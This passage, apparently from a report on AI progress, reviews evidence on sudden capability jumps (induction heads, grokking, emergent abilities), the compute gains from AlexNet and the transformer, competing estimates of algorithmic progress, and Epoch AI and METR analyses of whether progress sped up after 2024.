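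To test whether induction heads caused the jump, Olsson and colleagues altered the transformer so that each position automatically carried information about the previous token. One-layer models then made the jump, and deeper models made it earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the heads at test time removed almost all in-context learning. The evidence for large models is weaker because the researchers did not remove heads from their full-scale models and had only 15 snapshots of each large run, too few to tell how closely the formation of the heads coincided with the improvement in in-context learning.

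The jump appears in the total loss as a small bump, the only time in training when the loss starts to fall faster. A change visible in an average over thousands of tokens must affect a lot of text. The jump also makes some predictions worse. When the story first mentions "Mrs Potter", a model with induction heads gives "Potter" a lower probability than it did before the jump, because it now predicts "Dursley" after "Mrs".

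A sudden change in a network may be the sum of gradual changes in its parts. Singh and colleagues (2024), cited by Barez and colleagues, found that in controlled settings many heads slowly develop induction-like behaviour, and their effects add up to a sharp change. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues studied a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the emergence of the induction head. In this simple case, researchers can derive how long the plateau lasts before the induction head emerges. It grows with the square of the length of the text, so doubling the length makes the plateau four times as long.

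### Grokking

In a few small experiments, networks have taken far longer to generalize. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, like hours on a clock. In one task, division, they trained the network on half of the possible equations, with each number written as an arbitrary symbol, and tested it on the other half.

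After fewer than 1,000 training steps, the network answered nearly all of the training equations correctly but still did no better than chance on equations it hadn't seen. Its accuracy on the unseen equations began to rise only after about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. OpenAI's researchers named this late improvement grokking.

The rise was less sudden than people often think. It took up to 900,000 steps, several times longer than the wait before it. It looks abrupt because the best-known graph plots training steps on a logarithmic axis.

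Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network does during the wait before it generalizes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37, and showed it 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. The finished network turned each number into a rotation around a circle, combined the two rotations using trigonometric identities and scored each possible answer by how well it matched the total. It did this at five frequencies at once, which singles out the right answer because it scores highly at all of them, while the wrong answers' scores mostly cancel out.

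Once the researchers knew the method, they could look for it in earlier snapshots of the network. They measured the restricted loss, which is the error when the network can use only the five frequencies. If it falls, the general method is forming. They also measured the excluded loss, which is the error on the training sums when those frequencies are removed. If it rises, the network is relying more on the general method and less on memory. An epoch in the table is one pass over the training sums.

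| Epochs | What changes inside the network | Error on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorises the training sums | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The general method forms; restricted loss starts to fall and excluded loss rises | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade away | Drops suddenly |

Memorised answers fade because of weight decay, a setting that constantly shrinks all the weights. The general method solves the task with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it. The network had already learned this method before its error on unseen sums dropped. The error dropped when the memorised answers stopped interfering.

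Nanda and colleagues could define these measures only because they already understood the finished network, and the measures do not predict when the error will drop. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) proposes a measure that doesn't require this understanding. It tracks how far large weight updates would spread through a network. The measure rises continuously and crosses a threshold around the time of the jump. However, the main experiments train tiny networks on a rule with only four cases and test them on the same four, so they are weak evidence about generalization.

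Researchers can also cause or prevent grokking. Power and colleagues found that with more data, accuracy on the training equations and accuracy on unseen ones rise more closely together. In another task, near the smallest amount of data that worked, each further 1 percent cut in the data lengthened the median wait before the network generalized by 40 to 50 percent. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, a much older statistical method with no layers.

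Grokking therefore depends heavily on the set-up, and the usual set-up is very different from how language models are trained. A network that groks trains on a small dataset thousands of times, while a language model usually trains on each text only once or a few times. Barez and colleagues conclude that studies have not shown that the numerical findings carry over to large-scale pretraining.

### Abilities that appear with scale

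Jumps between finished models of different sizes would be more relevant to progress over the years. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, scores stay close to chance as compute grows and then rise well above it. They listed over 20 examples, including these:

| Ability | Models tested | Compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
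|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, with training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 9 × 10^19 |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Mathematical word problems, with written reasoning | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 5 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

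In the two rows that involve written steps, the figure is the threshold at which writing out the steps began to help. The thresholds in the table span a factor of about 28,000, so these abilities did not all appear at the same scale. The thresholds also depend on the method. With suitable training, LaMDA models benefited from written steps on eight-digit sums with less than 1/200 of the compute that GPT-3 needed for three-digit sums.

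The last row shows that a plateau doesn't necessarily mean the field lacks an idea. GPT-3 failed that test at every size, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training task was the cause. They suggested training a model of similar size that could process text in both directions. PaLM later passed the test with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much compute.

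Not every ability appears suddenly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, gives each task separate scores for how steadily and how suddenly performance improves with scale. Published examples of emergence come from the tasks that improve most suddenly. Developers also tend to train only a few sizes of each model, often several times apart in compute, so a steep but continuous rise between two sizes will look like a jump.

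### Whether the jumps come from the scoring

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many emergent abilities are artefacts of how researchers score models. Barez and colleagues give the example of exact-match scoring, which marks an answer correct only if every part is right. Such a score can jump while the probability of the correct answer rises smoothly.

Long proofs are an extreme case, but a task with only ten steps can show the same effect. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete 0.1 percent of ten-step tasks. At 90 percent accuracy per step it will complete 35 percent, and at 99 percent it will complete 90 percent. Roughly doubling the accuracy of each step, from 50 to 99 percent, therefore raises the completion rate about 900-fold.

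This explains a long flat stretch better than it explains a very steep rise. To go from completing 10 percent of ten-step tasks to completing 90 percent, a model must cut its error per step about twentyfold, from 21 percent to 1 percent. If every tenfold increase in compute halves the error, the model needs more than four such increases. The same improvement on 100-step tasks requires about a 22-fold cut, so making the task longer postpones the rise without making it much steeper. If a score rises steeply within a single tenfold increase in compute, the accuracy of the individual steps must have improved quickly too.

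Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. On six BIG-Bench tasks that seemed to show emergence, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models whose scores were no better than chance. They argued that all-or-nothing scoring is at best an incomplete explanation, because sudden gains also occur on tasks where a model only has to pick the right category.

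An all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters, because a program with a fatal error doesn't run and one false step makes a proof invalid. A smoother score can help researchers anticipate an ability, but it doesn't make the practical change any less abrupt.

Some jumps still appear when progress is measured on a continuous scale. Barez and colleagues cite four studies from 2024 to 2026 that found sharp changes in continuous scores, in the losses on individual examples or inside the network. In one of these studies, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) grouped training examples whose losses changed in similar ways. The groups corresponded to concepts that the model learned abruptly, at identifiable moments, without any unusual change in the total loss. The bump in the loss curve when induction heads form is another case, because loss is a continuous measure.

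Another check is to repeat a training run several times, changing only the random starting point. If the runs fall into separate groups, Barez and colleagues treat that as one sign of a distinct internal mechanism. Suppose a small model acquires a skill in one run out of ten, and a larger model acquires it in nine out of ten. The average score across many runs would rise smoothly with size, even though each trained model either had the skill or lacked it. Developers usually train their largest model only once, so they would see a jump, and its timing would depend partly on luck.

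Even a jump in a continuous measure may have gradual causes. In the two-layer network, *u* jumps while its logarithm climbs steadily. Whether learning is sudden therefore depends on what one measures. For forecasting, it matters more whether anyone can find the steadily changing quantity before the jump.

### How well researchers can predict a jump

The best method so far for predicting when an ability will appear works only a fairly short way ahead. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Snell and colleagues, who trained small models further on a target task, which makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring how the threshold for the ability moved with the amount of extra training, they could predict whether it would appear in models with up to four times as much compute and no extra training. This gives a laboratory that quadruples its compute every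 year about a year's notice, provided it knows which ability to test for.

Changes inside a network sometimes give warning too. The same survey cites a study of language models trained to fill in hidden words, in which attention heads that track grammar formed before the models improved on a grammar test. When the researchers suppressed this attention to grammar, the improvement came later. In other work, the parts of a network that recall facts formed during a plateau, before the model's knowledge improved.

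Nearly all of this evidence is retrospective. Researchers find a mechanism in a finished model and then trace it back through saved snapshots, so they already know what to look for. Barez and colleagues regard such signals as unproven until someone uses them to predict a jump before it happens. Variation between training runs adds to the uncertainty. When researchers repeat a run, abilities usually emerge at similar stages, but a few runs turn out very differently.

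### From one training run to the whole field

For the large models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the jump in in-context learning came 1 or 2 percent of the way through training. If it came after the same number of tokens in a run of 15 trillion, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, it would be over within the first 0.03 percent of the run. The public sees only finished models, which all have induction heads, so this jump does not show up on a graph of the best model available each year. The same is true of most jumps within a training run, and they are not evidence that the field advances in jumps.

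A jump within a run can become a jump between models if all earlier runs ended before it. The two-layer network gives a rough idea of how quickly this could happen. From a start of 0.000001, it reaches 10 percent of full strength at 5.8τ and 90 percent at 8.0τ. A laboratory whose last run ended at 5.8τ would need to train only 38 percent longer to get most of the skill. If it made its runs four times as long every year, it would reach that length in about 12 weeks, and its run from a year earlier would have shown no sign of the skill. Laboratories also change their models and data from year to year, so the real timing would be much less regular.

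Grokking suggests how this could happen by accident. A developer who had stopped training Power and colleagues' network after 10,000 steps would have concluded that it could only memorise. Someone who later trained it a hundred times longer would have found a large gain without changing the architecture. But the same network generalises much sooner with more data, so the developer could have found the gain with less training.

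A leap in general ability would normally need many skills to arrive at once. Induction heads, which improve predictions on all sorts of text, show that a widely useful mechanism can form quickly. But the overall effect of such a change can be modest, since small models with induction heads are still bad at most things people want from AI.

A single ability could be enough for a steep takeoff if it were the ability to do AI research without human help, and a model might gain that late in one training run. Experiments have shown networks improving abruptly on narrow tasks, but none has shown a network jumping across anything like the range of ability in Byrnes's single-run scenario.

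Developers would have more warning of a sudden change if they tested the model more often during training. A change that takes up 2 percent of a 100-day run lasts two days. Daily tests would probably catch it partway through, while monthly tests would probably show only the result. The tests would also have to measure the right ability, because the change might cause only a small bump in the total loss.

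## How much single ideas have improved AI

AlexNet in 2012 and the transformer in 2017 are the usual examples of a single idea making the whole field jump. The main idea behind each was older than the jump it supposedly caused. Researchers have now estimated how much compute the transformer saved.

### AlexNet and the missing ingredient

ImageNet is a collection of 14 million photographs labeled by what they show. From 2010, its annual competition gave every team the same set of about 1.2 million training images, and each team's program had to sort new images into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The figures below come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

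| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Average yearly cut since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 36% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 21% |

At the 2011 rate, AlexNet's improvement would have taken about five years. This agrees with AI Impacts' finding that the jump was worth less than ten years of progress, although one earlier interval is too little to establish a trend. The rate of improvement also rose, with winners cutting the error by an average of about 40 percent a year between 2012 and 2015. In 2015, ResNet's error rate fell below a trained person's, which is roughly 5 percent. Christiano expects new methods to overtake older ones like this, by improving faster, but in this case few people had been following the new method's progress before it pulled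 ahead.

AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image and can therefore recognise an edge or an eye wherever it appears. LeCun had developed such networks about 20 years earlier to read handwritten digits, and by the mid-1990s banks were using them to process cheques. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* finds few architectural differences between LeCun's networks and AlexNet. The big difference was size. AlexNet had 60 million weights in eight layers, while a network LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000 in seven.

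Nobody in 1998 had the chips or the images to train a network a thousand times larger. AlexNet's developers used two Nvidia gaming chips, which made training hundreds of times faster than on an ordinary processor. Nvidia did not announce CUDA, the software that lets programmers use such chips for other work, until 2006. Fei-Fei Li's team at Princeton first calculated that selecting and labelling the images with student helpers would take more than 18 years. Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, which had opened a couple of years earlier, cut that to two years.

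AlexNet included a new method called dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one of them. But dropout could not have made up for the missing chips and images. In *Nature of progress in deep learning*, Andrej can't think of any single thing that could have brought AlexNet about ten years earlier, only steady growth in the software and hardware that researchers share.

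Gwern argues in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* that deep learning was held back mainly by the cost of trial and error. Researchers who knew the right techniques could have produced impressive results years earlier on existing supercomputers, and those results would have justified paying for bigger networks and datasets. But finding the right techniques required many failed experiments on the same expensive machines.

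Some invented figures show how this could produce a jump. Suppose it takes 1,000 failed experiments to find a recipe that works, and each costs $100,000 in 1990. Anyone who already knew the recipe could demonstrate it for $100,000, but finding it would cost $100 million, which no sponsor would pay for a method with a poor record. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, by 2010 an experiment costs about $10 and the whole search about $10,000. A few graduate students can then find the recipe, and it can be scaled up right away on much more powerful hardware that already exists.

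Gwern adds that with little compute and data, researchers get better results by building their own knowledge into a program, as the ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011 did with hand-designed image features. The method that would do best at scale therefore looks worst for decades and attracts little money. Gwern thinks that if researchers had known what they were doing from the start, they would have seen a gradual rise in ability from the 1980s.

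Gwern thinks the field always had plenty of ideas but lacked the experimental results to tell the good ones from the bad. This explanation fits the pattern of a long plateau followed by a leap without involving a missing idea. Residual connections, which let signals skip layers and gave ResNet its name, had appeared in the 1980s but had no effect. The explanation accounts less well for the role of data, because researchers in 2002 would still have had no ImageNet to train on, however many experiments they ran. It also fits today's laboratories less well, since they can run many experiments, though they could still miss a method that starts to work only at a scale too expensive to try often.

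### What the transformer added

In 2014, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation model. Until then, such models had to compress a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it. In June 2017, Vaswani and colleagues at Google created the transformer by removing the recurrent layers and keeping the attention. A recurrent model such as an LSTM has to read 1,000 words in 1,000 successive steps, while a transformer in training can process all of them at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel.

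Scaling laws also predate the transformer's success. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues used about 50 years of GPU time at Baidu to train models on larger and larger shares of several datasets. In translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, the error fell as a power of the amount of data. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) lists several other studies from those years with the same pattern. For speech, the exponent was about 0.30, so ten times the recordings would halve the error. For language models that predict whole words, it was only 0.066, so halving the loss would have taken about 39,000 times as much text.

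Hestness and colleagues found that a better architecture lowered the error but did not change the exponent, which describes how quickly error falls as data grows. LSTMs with two or four layers and a recurrent network with quite a different design all improved at almost exactly the same rate. If every architecture behaved like this, a new one could save only a fixed proportion of data or compute, regardless of scale. However, all the language models in the study were recurrent, so the result does not cover the transformer.

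*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared transformers and LSTMs of the same size, using the same web text in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but they fell behind on later tokens, where an LSTM has to hold much more text in a fixed-size memory. A transformer's shape hardly affected its loss. One with six very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

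### Measuring an idea in compute

Researchers compare different kinds of ideas by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which each idea cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss. This gain is constant only if the old and new methods improve at the same rate when compute grows, though researchers often treat it as a fixed number.

Suppose that with compute *C*, the old method has a removable loss of aC^(−α) and the new method has one of bC^(−β). If the gain is *f*, the new method needs only C/f to match the old one:

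a · C^(−α) = b · (C/f)^(−β)

Solving for *f* gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the power of *C* is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. For example, with invented exponents of α = 0.04 for the old method and β = 0.05 for the new one, the power of *C* is 1 − 0.04/0.05 = 0.2, so 100,000 times as much compute multiplies the gain by 100,000^0.2 = 10.

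If these two methods are equally good at 10^15 operations, the new one is ten times as efficient at 10^20 and a hundred times as efficient at 10^25. At 10^10 operations it is only a tenth as efficient, and a researcher who tested it only at that scale would probably drop it. Gwern uses the same effect to explain the neglect of neural networks.

### Where the gains since 2012 came from

Ho and colleagues (2024) used data on hundreds of language models to estimate that better methods had made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which methods were responsible. The figures here are from the revised version of their study unless stated otherwise.

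Researchers started with a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Improvement | Gain on its own |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A better rule for updating the weights (AdamW) | 1.67× |
| A better way to encode word order (rotary encoding) | 1.44× |
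| A better function inside each unit (SwiGLU) | 1.17× |
| A better schedule for the learning rate | Less than 1.05× |

Multiplying such figures overstates the combined effect of the changes. By that method, four changes made to the transformer after 2017 should have given a 3.55-fold gain, but together they gave only a 1.33-fold gain. All the changes in the experiment, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain instead of the expected 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than it did in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines alone have improved.

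They then included estimates from other studies. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, might give a gain of 2x, better data up to 3x, and better ways of dividing text into tokens about 1.6x. This brings the combined gain to about 76x, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they compared the methods at different scales. They trained transformers with up to 29 million weights and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. At the compute levels of 2017, the fitted curves imply a gain of about 77 times. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so by the formula above, the gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. A transformer without the later improvements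 had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements hardly affected how fast the loss falls as compute grows.

The other change whose value grows with compute was a correction to Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing both equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute developers would have wasted by following the old rule, and combined this with their other results.

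| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes included in the total | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

Gains multiply, so it makes sense to compare them by counting doublings. A factor of 3,360 is 11.7 doublings, and the first two changes account for 10.3 of them, or 88 percent. Ho and colleagues' estimate is still 6.5 times larger than the 3,360-fold total. Better data or many small untested changes could explain the difference.

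The figure of 352 is a projection to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, tens of thousands of times more compute than any training run in the study, so a small error in the exponents matters a great deal. If the gap between them were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the losses measured at 10^16 operations. The transformer and the corrected balance would still account for most of the gain. The first version of the study put the total at over 20,000 for 10^23 operations, according to Epoch AI. Part of the difference comes from the larger compute figure.

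The comparison between the two architectures may also have been uneven. Developers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. But the experiments used training passages of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs do best early in a passage, so longer passages would probably have favoured the transformer even more.

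Mixture-of-experts models may not belong among the small changes either. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the models' advantage grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. These estimates differ widely, but both are well above the factor of 2 in the table's total.

### Why both sides can use this result

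If the extrapolation is roughly right, very few ideas mattered, as people who expect breakthroughs believe. One architecture accounts for nearly three-quarters of the gain, and the dozens of improvements published in the following years add little. Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture.

Gradualists can point out that much of the transformer's value came later, because nobody in 2017 could have trained a model large enough to get a 352-fold gain from it. Developers reached that scale by spending more on compute each year, and an outside observer would have seen steady improvement in methods even if nobody had invented anything new. The measured rate of improvement also depends on the baseline. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of successive mixture-of-experts transformers grows by 63 percent a year relative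 to an LSTM but doesn't grow relative to an ordinary transformer.

Still, not all of the transformer's benefit arrived gradually. At 2017 levels of compute, switching to it could already improve results as much as a 77-fold increase in compute. The compute used for notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, so the switch was in principle worth about three years of growth. In practice the gain took longer to arrive, because researchers first used the transformer for translation and needed time to scale it up for other purposes. By AI Impacts' measure, a three-year jump would be moderate, similar in size to AlexNet's.

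An idea of this kind could cause a larger leap if someone found it late. With the invented exponents above, a method brings a tenfold gain if it is discovered when developers use 10^20 operations, and a hundredfold gain if nobody finds it until they use 10^25. Forethought replies that such an idea would also become harder to miss. If the transformer were still unknown in 2026, a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, rather than the 1,000 of a well-built one, and its inventor would barely need careful tests to notice. This makes a long delay less likely, but only if someone tries the idea at a large scale. Laboratories usually test ideas in small runs first, where even the best ones may look ordinary.

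### How much of the gain is better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to text that is carefully filtered or written by other models for particular tasks, and they spend billions of dollars a year on data. Millidge also sees signs that new algorithms have begun to contribute more, including new architectures, better rules for updating weights and the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

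Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining model designs and datasets from different years. The designs ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo-2, an open model whose design represents 2025. The datasets ranged from about nine billion tokens of Reddit-recommended web pages to a much larger collection filtered for quality by a trained classifier. Patel and Han trained small models using these combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

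With 10^19 operations, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain and the newest design a 3.7-fold gain. Combining the two again gave less than the product of their gains, about 15-fold instead of 44-fold.

This result is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues, who trained all their models on the same text and so could not detect gains from better data. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so they could not detect the gain from replacing the LSTM. They also measured test scores instead of loss, and a dataset of educational text can raise scores on school-like questions without making a model better at predicting text in general.

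The advantage of better data may shrink with scale. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may learn more from a bigger, less selective dataset. Forethought cites a study that found developers with enough compute do best without filtering their data. Patel and Han add that better designs mattered less for saving compute than for making very large training runs possible, since such runs are prone to break down or run out of memory. Their measure does not include that contribution.

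### Estimates of the overall rate

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, draws on work by Gundlach and colleagues to argue that, apart from the transformer, methods have improved slowly. He estimates that other changes to the learning algorithm have produced perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, excluding the gain from correcting the balance of model size and data. He first guessed threefold to fivefold, and raised the figure after readers commented. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models.

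His estimate is far below that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that better methods contributed about a factor of 4 a year, which would compound to about 16,000 over seven years. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, finds that it can use only 40 percent of their capacity instead of the previous 60, and then works out how to get back to 60. This is a real improvement, but anyone who already counted the new chips at 60 percent would be counting the same gain twice. Amodei may also have meant only the current rate, since he cited an earlier estimate of 1.68 a year and thought progress had sped up.

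Byrnes checks his view against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, a drop of roughly 600-fold in seven years. He roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to code that makes better use of the chips, and 8 to better data. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or nearly a doubling every year. Byrnes chose the factors partly to match the total, so the breakdown shows only that his view is possible.

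Epoch AI's best guess is much higher, at a factor of 10 a year. It includes the tuning that developers do after pretraining, which most other estimates largely miss. One comparison in the same newsletter makes this rate hard to believe. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough for that. Better data and gains that grow with compute could each explain part of the gap.

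Scher (2025) gets a still higher rate by measuring the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of ability. The median estimate is a factor of 16 a year, and Scher's overall guess is 20. If a model cost $100 million to train, matching it a year later would cost about $6 million at the median rate, compared with $33 million at Ho and colleagues' rate.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
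|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Learning algorithms since 2018, without the transformer or the corrected balance | 1.3× |
| Patel and Han | Data and model design in small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, from historical models | 3× (range 1.5 to 64) |
| Epoch AI | All training, including later tuning | 10× (range 2 to 50) |
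| Scher | Catching up with existing models | 20× (range 2 to 200) |

Catching up to the best models can take much less compute than surpassing them. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of BERT's performance and took only 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, and distillation gives no direct way to surpass the best existing model. Fast catch-up is therefore evidence that others could copy a breakthrough quickly, but it is little evidence of how much a new idea would improve the best models.

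The historical estimates are also fragile. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a monthly trend would imply that compute efficiency improves more than 200-million-fold a year. Statistical models avoid such absurd results, but they often rely on the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill criticizes this assumption and argues that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than one such model's estimate.

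The rate matters to Byrnes's dispute with Greenblatt, who expects a new kind of AI to start out clumsy and need years of refinement. If eight years of work on the transformer produced only about a tenfold gain in its learning algorithm, a new method might be close to its best soon after its discovery. AlexNet is a counterexample, because Hernandez and Brown, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, found that by 2019 researchers could match its performance with 44 times less compute. Byrnes also accepts that better code alone can make a hasty first version of a system about 20 times more efficient.

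## Whether AI progress has sped up since 2024, and why

These yearly rates are averages over long periods, so they would hide a change of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests for one directly by checking whether each of four measures of what finished models can do has risen faster than a straight line from 2023 onward.

| Measure | What it covers | Did progress speed up? |
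|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Many benchmarks combined into one score | Yes |
| METR time horizon | Length of task a model completes half the time | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Problems from school contests up to research level | Yes |
| WeirdML index | Unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts to submit working code | No |

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The horizon has grown exponentially, so Epoch AI uses its logarithm. If the logarithm starts to rise twice as fast, the horizon's doubling time halves, for example from eight months to four.

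For the mathematics index, Epoch AI needed a scale that could hold both old and new models, since an old model fails nearly all the hard questions and a new one passes nearly all the easy ones. It assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* = 1, a model has a 50 percent chance when its ability equals the difficulty, and an 88 percent chance when it is two points higher. The units come from this formula, not from anything in the world. A different scale could rank the models identically and still bend a straight line into a curve, so "twice as fast" means less on an index than it would for a car.

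### Eight curves, tested on later models

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Others included a line with one bend, a quadratic, an exponential, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering.

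A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a stiff one, so the researchers judged the curves by their forecasts. For ECI, they first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the scores over the next six months. Then they added one more data point and repeated both steps. They also checked that more frequent releases had not made progress look faster than it was.

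Across the three measures that sped up, the pair of separate lines forecast best. Reasoning models began above the old trend and then improved about two to three times as fast. The faster improvement matters more than the initial jump, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an index used to rise by 6 points a year, and reasoning models bring a jump of 5 points followed by a rise of 15 points a year. By AI Impacts' measure, the jump equals ten months of earlier progress. After two years, the index has gained 35 points instead of 12. The jump accounts for 5 of the extra 23 points, and the steeper slope for the other 18.

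On individual measures, several smoothly bending curves forecast almost as well as one with a sharp break in 2024, so it is unclear whether progress sped up suddenly that year or gradually around that time. Within a few months, developers also used more reinforcement learning, let models produce long written reasoning, and used more compute on each answer.

WeirdML may have missed the speed-up because it gives models few attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not trained them for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect. But the three measures that did show a speed-up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best, so they are weak evidence of a speed-up in other areas.

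The public record since then shows a fast pace but no obvious second speed-up. The ECI scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2026 the top score was 166, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Scores therefore rose by roughly 18 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, a period that includes the arrival of reasoning models, and by roughly 15 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

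### Whether messier work has sped up too

METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), appeared on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The earlier plot had shown the time horizon doubling every four months.

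Models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but choosing what is worth testing is a large part of research.

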